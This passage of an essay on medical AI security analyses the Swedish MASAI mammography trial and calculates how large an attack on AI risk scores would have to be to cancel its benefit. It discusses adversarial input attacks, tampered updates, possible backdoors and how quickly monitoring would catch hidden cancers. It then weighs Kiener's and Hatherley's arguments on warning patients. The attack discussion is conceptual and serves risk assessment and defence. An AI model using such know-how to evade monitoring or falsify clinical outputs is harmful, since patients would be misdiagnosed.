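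Radiologists always saw the score because Lång and colleagues wanted to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women for more tests, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. False positives did not rise, so the bias seems to have done no harm in the trial. But an attacker who lowered a score would both remove the second reader and suggest to the first that there was nothing to find. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much if studies keep showing that it is safe.

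### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with the raw counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years.

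| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduction in readings among the first 80,000 women would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

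The result for interval cancers is weaker than the publicity suggested. According to the announcement on ecancer, AI reduced them by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also calls the reduction nonsignificant.

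The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so over the whole period doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in that group. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about the same in both groups. Some of the 65 may be due to chance. Others are probably cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, and some may be overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the patient, who then has unnecessary treatment. Overdiagnosis also raises the sensitivity figure, because each extra cancer counts as a correct detection.

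In the safety analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. The expert panel is more optimistic about the whole trial because most of the extra cancers found in it were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Only later screening rounds can show whether finding the extra cancers benefits patients.

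### The break-even calculation

Suppose an attack hides a share *q* of the cancers that screening with AI would have found. The gain in detection disappears when

6.4 × (1 − *q*) = 5.0

so *q* is about 22%. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, AI would raise the number of cancers found from 500 to 640, and an attack would have to hide 140 of them to cancel the gain.

The calculation assumes that the Swedish detection rates apply elsewhere, that every cancer matters equally, and that the attack has no effect on screening without AI. It also leaves out the radiologists' time. At break-even, screening with AI would find as many cancers as screening without it, with 44% fewer readings.

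Given the confidence interval for the gain in detection, *q* could be anywhere from 8% to 34%. It could be lower in other countries. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports that a British trial found AI could increase detection by 10.4%, which would make *q* about 9%. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

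To hide 22% of cancers, an attacker would have to falsify the scores of more than 22% of them, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. A single radiologist without AI might therefore find about 4.56 per 1,000. If an attacker gave every cancer a falsely low score and the radiologist ignored the score, detection would fall from 6.4 to 4.56 per 1,000, a loss of 29%. To cut detection by 22%, the attacker would have to falsify the scores of about three-quarters of all cancers.

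A radiologist who trusts the score would do worse. If she missed 60% of the cancers with falsified scores, like the hypothetical reviewer who saw the AI's diagnosis first, the attacker would need to falsify the scores of only 36% of cancers. This estimate excludes forged images, which would also fool a radiologist working without AI.

### What the calculation leaves out

Finding more cancers is not the same as saving lives, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. A much stricter calculation would count only interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive. The AI group had 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women. If every cancer that an attack hid later appeared as an interval cancer, the attack would cancel this gain by hiding

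0.21 / 6.4 ≈ 3%

of the cancers. That is too harsh in one way, since some hidden cancers would wait until the next screening. But it may be too generous in another, because the 0.21 could itself be due to chance.

An attacker could cause false alarms instead of hiding cancers. With a specificity of 98.5%, screening already recalls nearly 1,500 healthy women for every 100,000 it examines. Doubling that number would not change *q*, but false positives cause anxiety and can lead to unnecessary invasive procedures, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out.

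Averages also don't reflect the risk to a woman who is targeted individually. If an attacker hides one politician's tumour, *q* for the programme is still practically zero, but she may die. The possibility of such an attack is a stronger reason to protect the system, however good its average results are, than to stop using AI for everyone.

Finally, one flaw can affect many clinics. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that competition may leave a single AI in charge of a task, partly because hospitals will feel obliged to use the best one and partly because a system with more users gets more data to learn from. A routine update can then change results everywhere, and a tampered update would reach just as many women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of one program gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found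 at screening, an improvement on 87.1% for the older version.

### Precaution or expected benefit

People who want to limit AI can object that the break-even figure is useless without the probability of an attack, which nobody knows. They would rather avoid a harm that is deliberate, hard to detect and able to affect many clinics at once than rely on the average outcome being favourable. Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2020) give this worry some support in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*. In their example, a slight change to a patient's laboratory results significantly altered an AI's estimate of her risk of dying.

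The software also raises a question of fairness. A woman invited for screening did not choose it and cannot inspect it. If the hospital installs it mainly to save radiologists' time, she bears a risk for someone else's benefit.

Their opponents reply that she bears a risk either way. If the Swedish results hold, a programme of 100,000 women that gives up AI will miss about 140 cancers each year, even if nobody attacks it. The German screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers despite using two human readers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Radiologists working without AI also depend on an image archive that criminals can attack.

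Those who would limit AI are right that an unknown probability is not necessarily a low one. But precaution is a good guide only when one option is safe, and reading mammograms without AI is not safe. Someone who thinks deliberate harm is worse can give it more weight. If each cancer an attacker hides counts as two, the break-even point falls from 22% to 11%. Lowering it to 1% would take a weight of 22, and it is hard to see why a woman with a missed tumour should care that much about the cause.

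Hospitals can also take precautions in how they use AI. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score was high enough, the case was discussed at a meeting even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. An attacker who controlled the AI could stop it from finding extra cancers or flood the meetings with false alarms, but two radiologists would still read every mammogram. This approach saves the radiologists no time, so a programme that is short of them may not be able to use it.

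### Why the task matters

The break-even point changes a lot when no radiologist reads the images. In the MASAI safety analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that the AI scored 1 to 7, and 208 among the 2,875 that it scored 10. Letting the AI clear the low-scoring examinations would have saved at least another 30,464 readings and missed six of the 244 cancers. The true number of missed cancers might be a little higher, because the radiologists knew the scores were low and may have overlooked some.

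*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* similarly reports that the AI gave scores of 1 to 7 to 26 of the 949 cancers (2.7%) that radiologists had found at screening. A programme could reasonably accept missing that share of cancers to save radiologists so much time.

The security risk is a better reason for caution. If no radiologist reads the low-scoring mammograms, every cancer that an attacker moves into that group is missed. Falsifying the scores of about 20% of cancers would then cancel the gain in detection, compared with three-quarters when a radiologist reads the images and judges them independently of the AI. A hospital could reduce this risk by having radiologists check a random sample of the low-scoring mammograms, but the sample would have to be large because cancers are so rare in this group.

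Autonomous AI may still be worthwhile where the alternative is worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist checking the result. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If an attack hid every case of disease, a patient who would otherwise have had no eye examination would be no better off, and she might be worse off if false reassurance stopped her from seeking help later.

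Drug dosing is different again, because a wrong dose can injure a patient within hours. Suppose software that sets the daily dose of a blood thinner prevents one serious bleed a year for every 1,000 patients, and a grossly excessive dose causes a serious bleed in half of patients. An attack that gave every patient such a dose for one day would cause 500 bleeds per 1,000 patients, as many as the software prevents in 500 years. If a fixed limit on the dose reduced the risk from 50% to 2%, the attack would still cancel 20 years of benefit. These numbers are invented, but they show why a hospital should demand much stronger protection for dosing than for a second opinion on a mammogram.

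Sparrow and Hatherley describe two accidents that make the danger more plausible. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients overdoses while its operators trusted it despite troubling clinical signs. In another case, a patient received 37 times the intended dose of an antibiotic because staff ignored several computer warnings. Neither accident was an attack, but staff who trust a machine too much, or have become used to ignoring its alarms, would struggle to stop one.

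### How often attacks would have to happen

For breast screening, the remaining question is how often attacks would have to happen to make AI a bad choice. If there are *r* attacks a year, each hides a share *h* of cancers, and each lasts *t* years before somebody finds it, the average share hidden is

*q* = *r* × *h* × *t*

A programme can shorten *t* by counting the cancers it finds. One that screens 100,000 women a year should find about 53 a month, and that number would typically vary by about seven by chance. An attack that hid half of the cancers would stand out after one month, and one that hid 22% after about four. One that hid 5% might take more than five years to notice. Diagnoses also take time to confirm, and the MASAI researchers waited about six weeks after enrolling the last women in the safety analysis before extracting their data. The table includes this delay and assumes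 that every attack affects the whole programme.

| Share of cancers hidden | Time to notice | Attacks needed to cancel the gain in detection (*q* = 22%) | Attacks needed on the strict measure (*q* = 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 months | 2 a year | 1 every 3 years |
| 22% | 5.5 months | 2 a year | 1 every 3 years |
| 5% | Nearly 6 years | Impossible | 1 every 9 years |

The rates in the third column are far higher than any on record. Even ransomware hit less than 1% of American hospitals a year between 2016 and 2021, and there is no known attack on the output of clinical AI. If an attack that hid half of all cancers had a 1% chance of starting in any year, it would have to go unnoticed for about 44 years to cancel the gain in detection, or six and a half years on the strict measure.

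These detection times depend on somebody watching the numbers. Lång and colleagues monitored the recall rate during the trial in case it fell, and they say that hospitals using AI need a system for monitoring how well it performs. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says there that getting started mainly means connecting the software to existing IT systems. Monitoring takes more work, partly because every legitimate update can change the expected count.

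The MASAI researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms to test updated versions of the software on women whose outcomes they already know. A screening programme could do the same before installing an update. If the new version missed many more cancers, the programme would find out before using it on any patient, but the test would not reveal a backdoor.

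## A proposal to warn patients that AI can be attacked

In 2020, Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that doctors must sometimes warn patients that criminals could attack the AI involved in their care. His proposal is a possible middle course between using less AI and leaving the problem to engineers. A patient about to have an operation can decide more for herself, if she is told about the risks, than a woman being screened, because a screening programme chooses its software for thousands of women at once.

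Suppose a piano teacher has a growth in her neck, close to the spinal cord, and software has rated it almost certainly malignant from her MRI scan. Her surgeon agrees after looking at the scan himself, and recommends an operation that carries a small risk of paralysing her hands. He has to decide whether to tell her that somebody could have altered the scan to mislead the software.

### Consent and the duty to warn

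Kiener offers two reasons why the surgeon might have to tell her. One is that he needs her consent to operate, and consent is valid only if she knows the relevant facts. If he leaves out an important risk, her consent may be invalid even if she signed the form. The other is a more general duty to warn patients about possible harm, which also covers care that does not need formal consent, such as prescribing. If the software had only helped to choose her painkillers, the surgeon might still have to warn her.

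Doctors do not have to mention every risk. On the widely held view that Kiener adopts, whether they must disclose a risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how probable it is. Doctors should consider what a reasonable person would find significant and what matters to the particular patient. Since the 2015 UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, lawyers and philosophers have argued that even a risk of paralysis well below 1% can require disclosure. Kiener points out that a concert pianist or a piano teacher would be especially worried about slight paralysis of the hands.

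Kiener focuses on "input attacks", which alter the data an AI receives and include adversarial examples. He considers them a new kind of vulnerability because the AI itself works normally, so there is no bug to fix and no trace in the system. These attacks could lead to unnecessary surgery or misdirect an operation. He also thinks deliberate harm matters more than an equally severe accident, because the attacker violates the patient's rights as well as injuring her. That is a reason to give attacks some extra weight, though it does not establish how much.

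His evidence on likelihood is weaker. He cites attacks on hospitals in several countries and a 600% rise in some traditional cyberattacks during the Covid-19 pandemic. This shows that criminals target hospitals, but not that they alter scans to fool AI. He has no data for estimating the risk of an altered scan, whereas a surgeon can estimate the risk of paralysis by counting past operations.

### Is a crime a medical risk?

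Several American courts have held that doctors must disclose only "inherent" risks, those inseparable from the procedure itself. Kiener notes that many other countries, including Germany, take a similar view. Under this rule, a surgeon need not warn patients that he might operate carelessly, and it seems to follow that he need not warn them about strangers' crimes either. Kiener accepts that doctors are not criminologists and cannot predict who will attack their patients.

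But he argues that the risk from input attacks is inherent. The software works as designed and the surgeon does nothing wrong, so no procedure that uses this kind of AI can avoid the vulnerability.

The fact that AI can be attacked is not enough to show that patients face a risk they should be warned about. Somebody could swap a patient's tablets for poison without the pharmacist making a mistake, but doctors do not list this among the risks of taking the tablets. The danger also varies between hospitals, since those that check digital signatures on their scans are harder to attack.

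Two of Kiener's other arguments are better because they do not depend on the word "inherent". He doubts that a reasonable person would stop caring about a risk merely because a criminal would cause it. He also imagines two treatments that are identical except that one uses AI, which adds a medical benefit and a vulnerability to input attacks. A surgeon who described only the benefit would give a one-sided account. In an article for The Conversation, Kiener adds that doctors already have to disclose the risks their equipment poses.

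The comparison between the two treatments works for invisible noise but not for a forged tumour, because a patient who chose the treatment without AI would still face that danger.

Kiener does not address the objection that a warning would alarm patients. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises a similar concern from Michelle Mello and colleagues, that telling patients about every AI tool could overwhelm them and erode trust. If the piano teacher really has cancer, a frightening warning might lead her to delay an operation she needs. But surgeons already discuss paralysis and death with patients, so alarm alone cannot justify silence. Kiener's discussion of biased AI suggests a further reply. People tend to assume that machines are free of human failings, so saying nothing may leave a patient with a false belief.

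### Hatherley's reply

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues against a general duty to tell patients about such software. He asks whether a doctor who says nothing does something wrong, not whether telling the patient would be better. He also considers only software that advises doctors and does not keep learning after approval, which would include the piano teacher's software but not a surgical robot. Kiener claims only that disclosure is necessary in some circumstances, especially when a patient's health depends critically on AI, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

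The argument from risk is the only one of the four Hatherley examines that involves deliberate attack. He thinks the danger is exaggerated, for three reasons:

- The main threat is insurance fraud, which he says poses no serious risk to patients.
- Attacks are easy to detect. He cites a study in which simple detectors achieved an AUROC of over 0.98.
- Ransomware has already harmed patients, yet nobody asks doctors to warn about it.

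He dismisses fraud too quickly, since it can lead to unnecessary surgery. But a duty to warn would not protect the patient from it, because the doctor who would have to warn her is the attacker.

The point about detection is not very reassuring either. A detector helps only if the hospital has installed one, and researchers have since designed attacks that are harder to detect.

The comparison with ransomware is harder for Kiener to answer, because ransomware is the greater danger and no altered scan is known to have harmed a patient. If the surgeon need not warn patients about ransomware, it is odd to insist that he warn them about altered scans.

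Kiener could reply that doctors should disclose both. Tully, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Connected Medical Technology and Cybersecurity Informed Consent*, propose something close to this for devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. But they say it would be hard, because many clinicians know little about cybersecurity, nobody has measured the risk well, and a software update can change the risk after the patient has agreed. Patients who want an advanced pacemaker may also be unable to get one that doesn't connect to a network. Tully and colleagues suggest that manufacturers might explain the risks instead, since their representatives already give surgeons technical advice.

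The risk-based argument also applies to ordinary failures. Hatherley thinks that when software performs poorly in a new hospital, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it, not ask patients to accept the danger. A hospital can check for poor performance through silent testing, in which the software analyses real patients' data before anybody uses its results.

Hatherley says it would be a double standard to make doctors disclose the software's biases but not their own. Kiener had argued that the two cases differ because patients already know that people are biased. Critics say that doctors trust software too readily. Hatherley answers that experts often distrust algorithms, so they may be more likely to act on their own biases than on the software's. The experiments with manipulated advice count against this answer, since even specialists often followed the advice.

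### Rights, relevance and autonomy

The other three arguments Hatherley disputes concern the use of AI in general. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm claim that patients may refuse any diagnosis involving AI, because they have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as AI taking control of important institutions. If so, patients would need to know when doctors use AI. Hatherley replies that people have rational concerns about many healthcare practices that they have no right to refuse. To honor refusals, a hospital might also have to maintain a second set of equipment without AI. If its MRI scanner uses machine learning, it may have no AI-free scan to offer the piano teacher.

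Another argument is that the use of AI is "material", meaning relevant enough to affect a patient's decision. Jessica Findley and colleagues treat information as material if it would change many patients' minds. Hatherley objects that in a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay surgeon, but this would not oblige the surgeon to tell them. He also says that doctors do not disclose everything that influences them, such as a half-remembered lecture, and that a reasonable patient would not have an irrational dislike of algorithms.

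These replies are less convincing when the subject is an attack. A stranger who breaks into the hospital's image archive could alter a scan, but not a surgeon's memory of a lecture. It is also not irrational or prejudiced for the piano teacher to ask whether somebody could have tampered with her scan. Whether the information is material depends on how likely the tampering is and what she could do about it.

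The last argument is that AI can undermine a patient's autonomy. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, favoured treatments likely to prolong life over those that would preserve its quality. Doctors may also be unable to explain an opaque program's advice. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that telling a patient about an opaque program does not make the program easier to explain.

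### What patients say about hacking

Some patients have raised the risk of attacks without being warned by a doctor. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, held 15 focus groups with 87 people in 2019 and 2020. Participants were generally enthusiastic about medical AI, but some worried that criminals would hack and manipulate it. One asked what would happen if the system went down after doctors had lost the skill to read scans themselves. Participants wanted to be able to opt out, but they also expected doctors to protect them from the software's mistakes.

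The groups were not typical of the public. Nearly half of the participants had worked in healthcare or health science, 93% were white, and none reported any experience of AI in their own care. For *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine English heart patients, eight of whom had taken part in a trial of AI that reads heart scans. Patients in this group also mentioned cyberattacks, and wanted doctors to be able to use their own skills if the AI failed.

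When people talk about hacking, though, they often mean theft of their data. *Consumer opinion on the use of machine learning in healthcare settings*, a 2025 review, found concerns about data privacy in nearly all the papers it covered, including fears of hacking and spying on health records. In *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management*, most interviewees were not worried about data security, and one seemed resigned to hacking as part of modern life. A surgeon who said only that "the AI could be hacked" might therefore make the piano teacher worry about her privacy instead of her diagnosis.

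Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults in a recent survey said it was very true that they would want to be notified if their doctor used AI, and 60% would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on it. Patients in the 2026 study *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* were divided. One said of his doctor's software, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

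Professionals disagree too. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, another 2026 study, patient advocates and ethicists often favoured telling patients, while doctors feared overwhelming them. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. The comparison is fair for routine software, but an attacker could use AI to harm a patient, which is unlikely with a suture.

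### What the piano teacher could do

*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review, gives practical reasons for telling patients about AI. Patients who know about it can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that others have missed. The piano teacher could ask for a radiologist who has not seen the software's result to read her scan, which would be a good check against invisible noise. If she feared a forgery, she could ask for another scan or, if it were safe, a biopsy.

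She might instead refuse the software. Suppose, to use invented figures, that doctors misdiagnose 4% of growths like hers with AI and 5% without it. Refusing AI would then reduce her risk of misdiagnosis only if the chance of a successful, undetected attack on her scan was more than about 1%. For an ordinary patient, that chance is probably far below 1%, though a politician with dangerous enemies might reasonably judge it to be higher.

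She also has to be able to refuse in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, says doctors should respect a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or worse care. If the hospital has cut its radiology staff because the software saves time, she may wait weeks for a reading without it, and any cancer she has could grow in that time.

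Most of the useful precautions do not depend on warning patients. If an independent reading is worthwhile before risky spinal surgery, the hospital should arrange one for every such patient. Otherwise, only patients confident enough to question a surgeon would get one.

In a 2025 *JAMA* article, Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu propose a way to decide what to tell patients. According to Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, they consider the risk of physical harm and the patient's ability to act on the information. If both are high, doctors should ask for consent. If only one is high, they should notify the patient, and if both are low, they need to do neither. An error could seriously harm the piano teacher, so the surgeon should at least tell her about the software, and he should ask for her consent to use it if she has a real alternative.

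The proposal also takes into account whether a doctor is likely to catch errors before they reach the patient. Stanford Law School objects that doctors often defer to AI, and that few hospitals can judge the remaining risk. It cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that cannot assess a tool may decide that no disclosure is needed because that takes the least work. The article compares medical disclosure with online privacy notices, which most people cannot realistically read or negotiate. It acknowledges that almost no research has examined whether patients understand disclosures about AI or use their right to opt out.

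### Who is responsible after a warning

Hatherley's most persuasive objection is that disclosure could shift responsibility from hospitals, regulators and software makers to patients. If the piano teacher signs a form that mentions cyberattacks, the hospital may later claim that she accepted the risk. Kiener's own paper partly supports this worry. He says that patients who validly consent take on responsibility for bias as an inherent risk and give up some later grounds for complaint. He sees this as a reason to disclose, since people should know what they are taking on. But if the same reasoning applied to attacks, the piano teacher would be accepting responsibility for a network she could not inspect or repair.

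Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that a patient's consent cannot make an inadequate tool acceptable to use. They distinguish choices that depend on a patient's values, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot, from features of the hospital that nobody can opt out of, such as automated sepsis alerts. For both, the hospital must first have good evidence that the tool is safe and effective. The security of an image archive falls in the second category, like the sterility of an operating theatre, which surgeons do not ask patients to negotiate.

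But a law could require disclosure without relieving the hospital or the maker of any duty. Even if Hatherley is right that silence is not a moral failing, a democracy may require disclosure because most people want it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that Italian law now requires doctors to tell patients whenever they use AI in their care. In Italy, the surgeon would have to tell the patient that he used the software, which is not the same as warning her that someone could attack it.

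A general warning about attacks would give the piano teacher little to act on, but a specific one could be very useful. Suppose the hospital discovers that an intruder had access to its image archive during the week of her scan. The risk is then no longer remote, and repeating the scan is a practical way to reduce it. Under Kiener's criteria, the surgeon should tell her before she agrees to the operation. The hospital should pay for the new scan and postpone the operation, if it is safe to wait, until a radiologist has compared the two scans.
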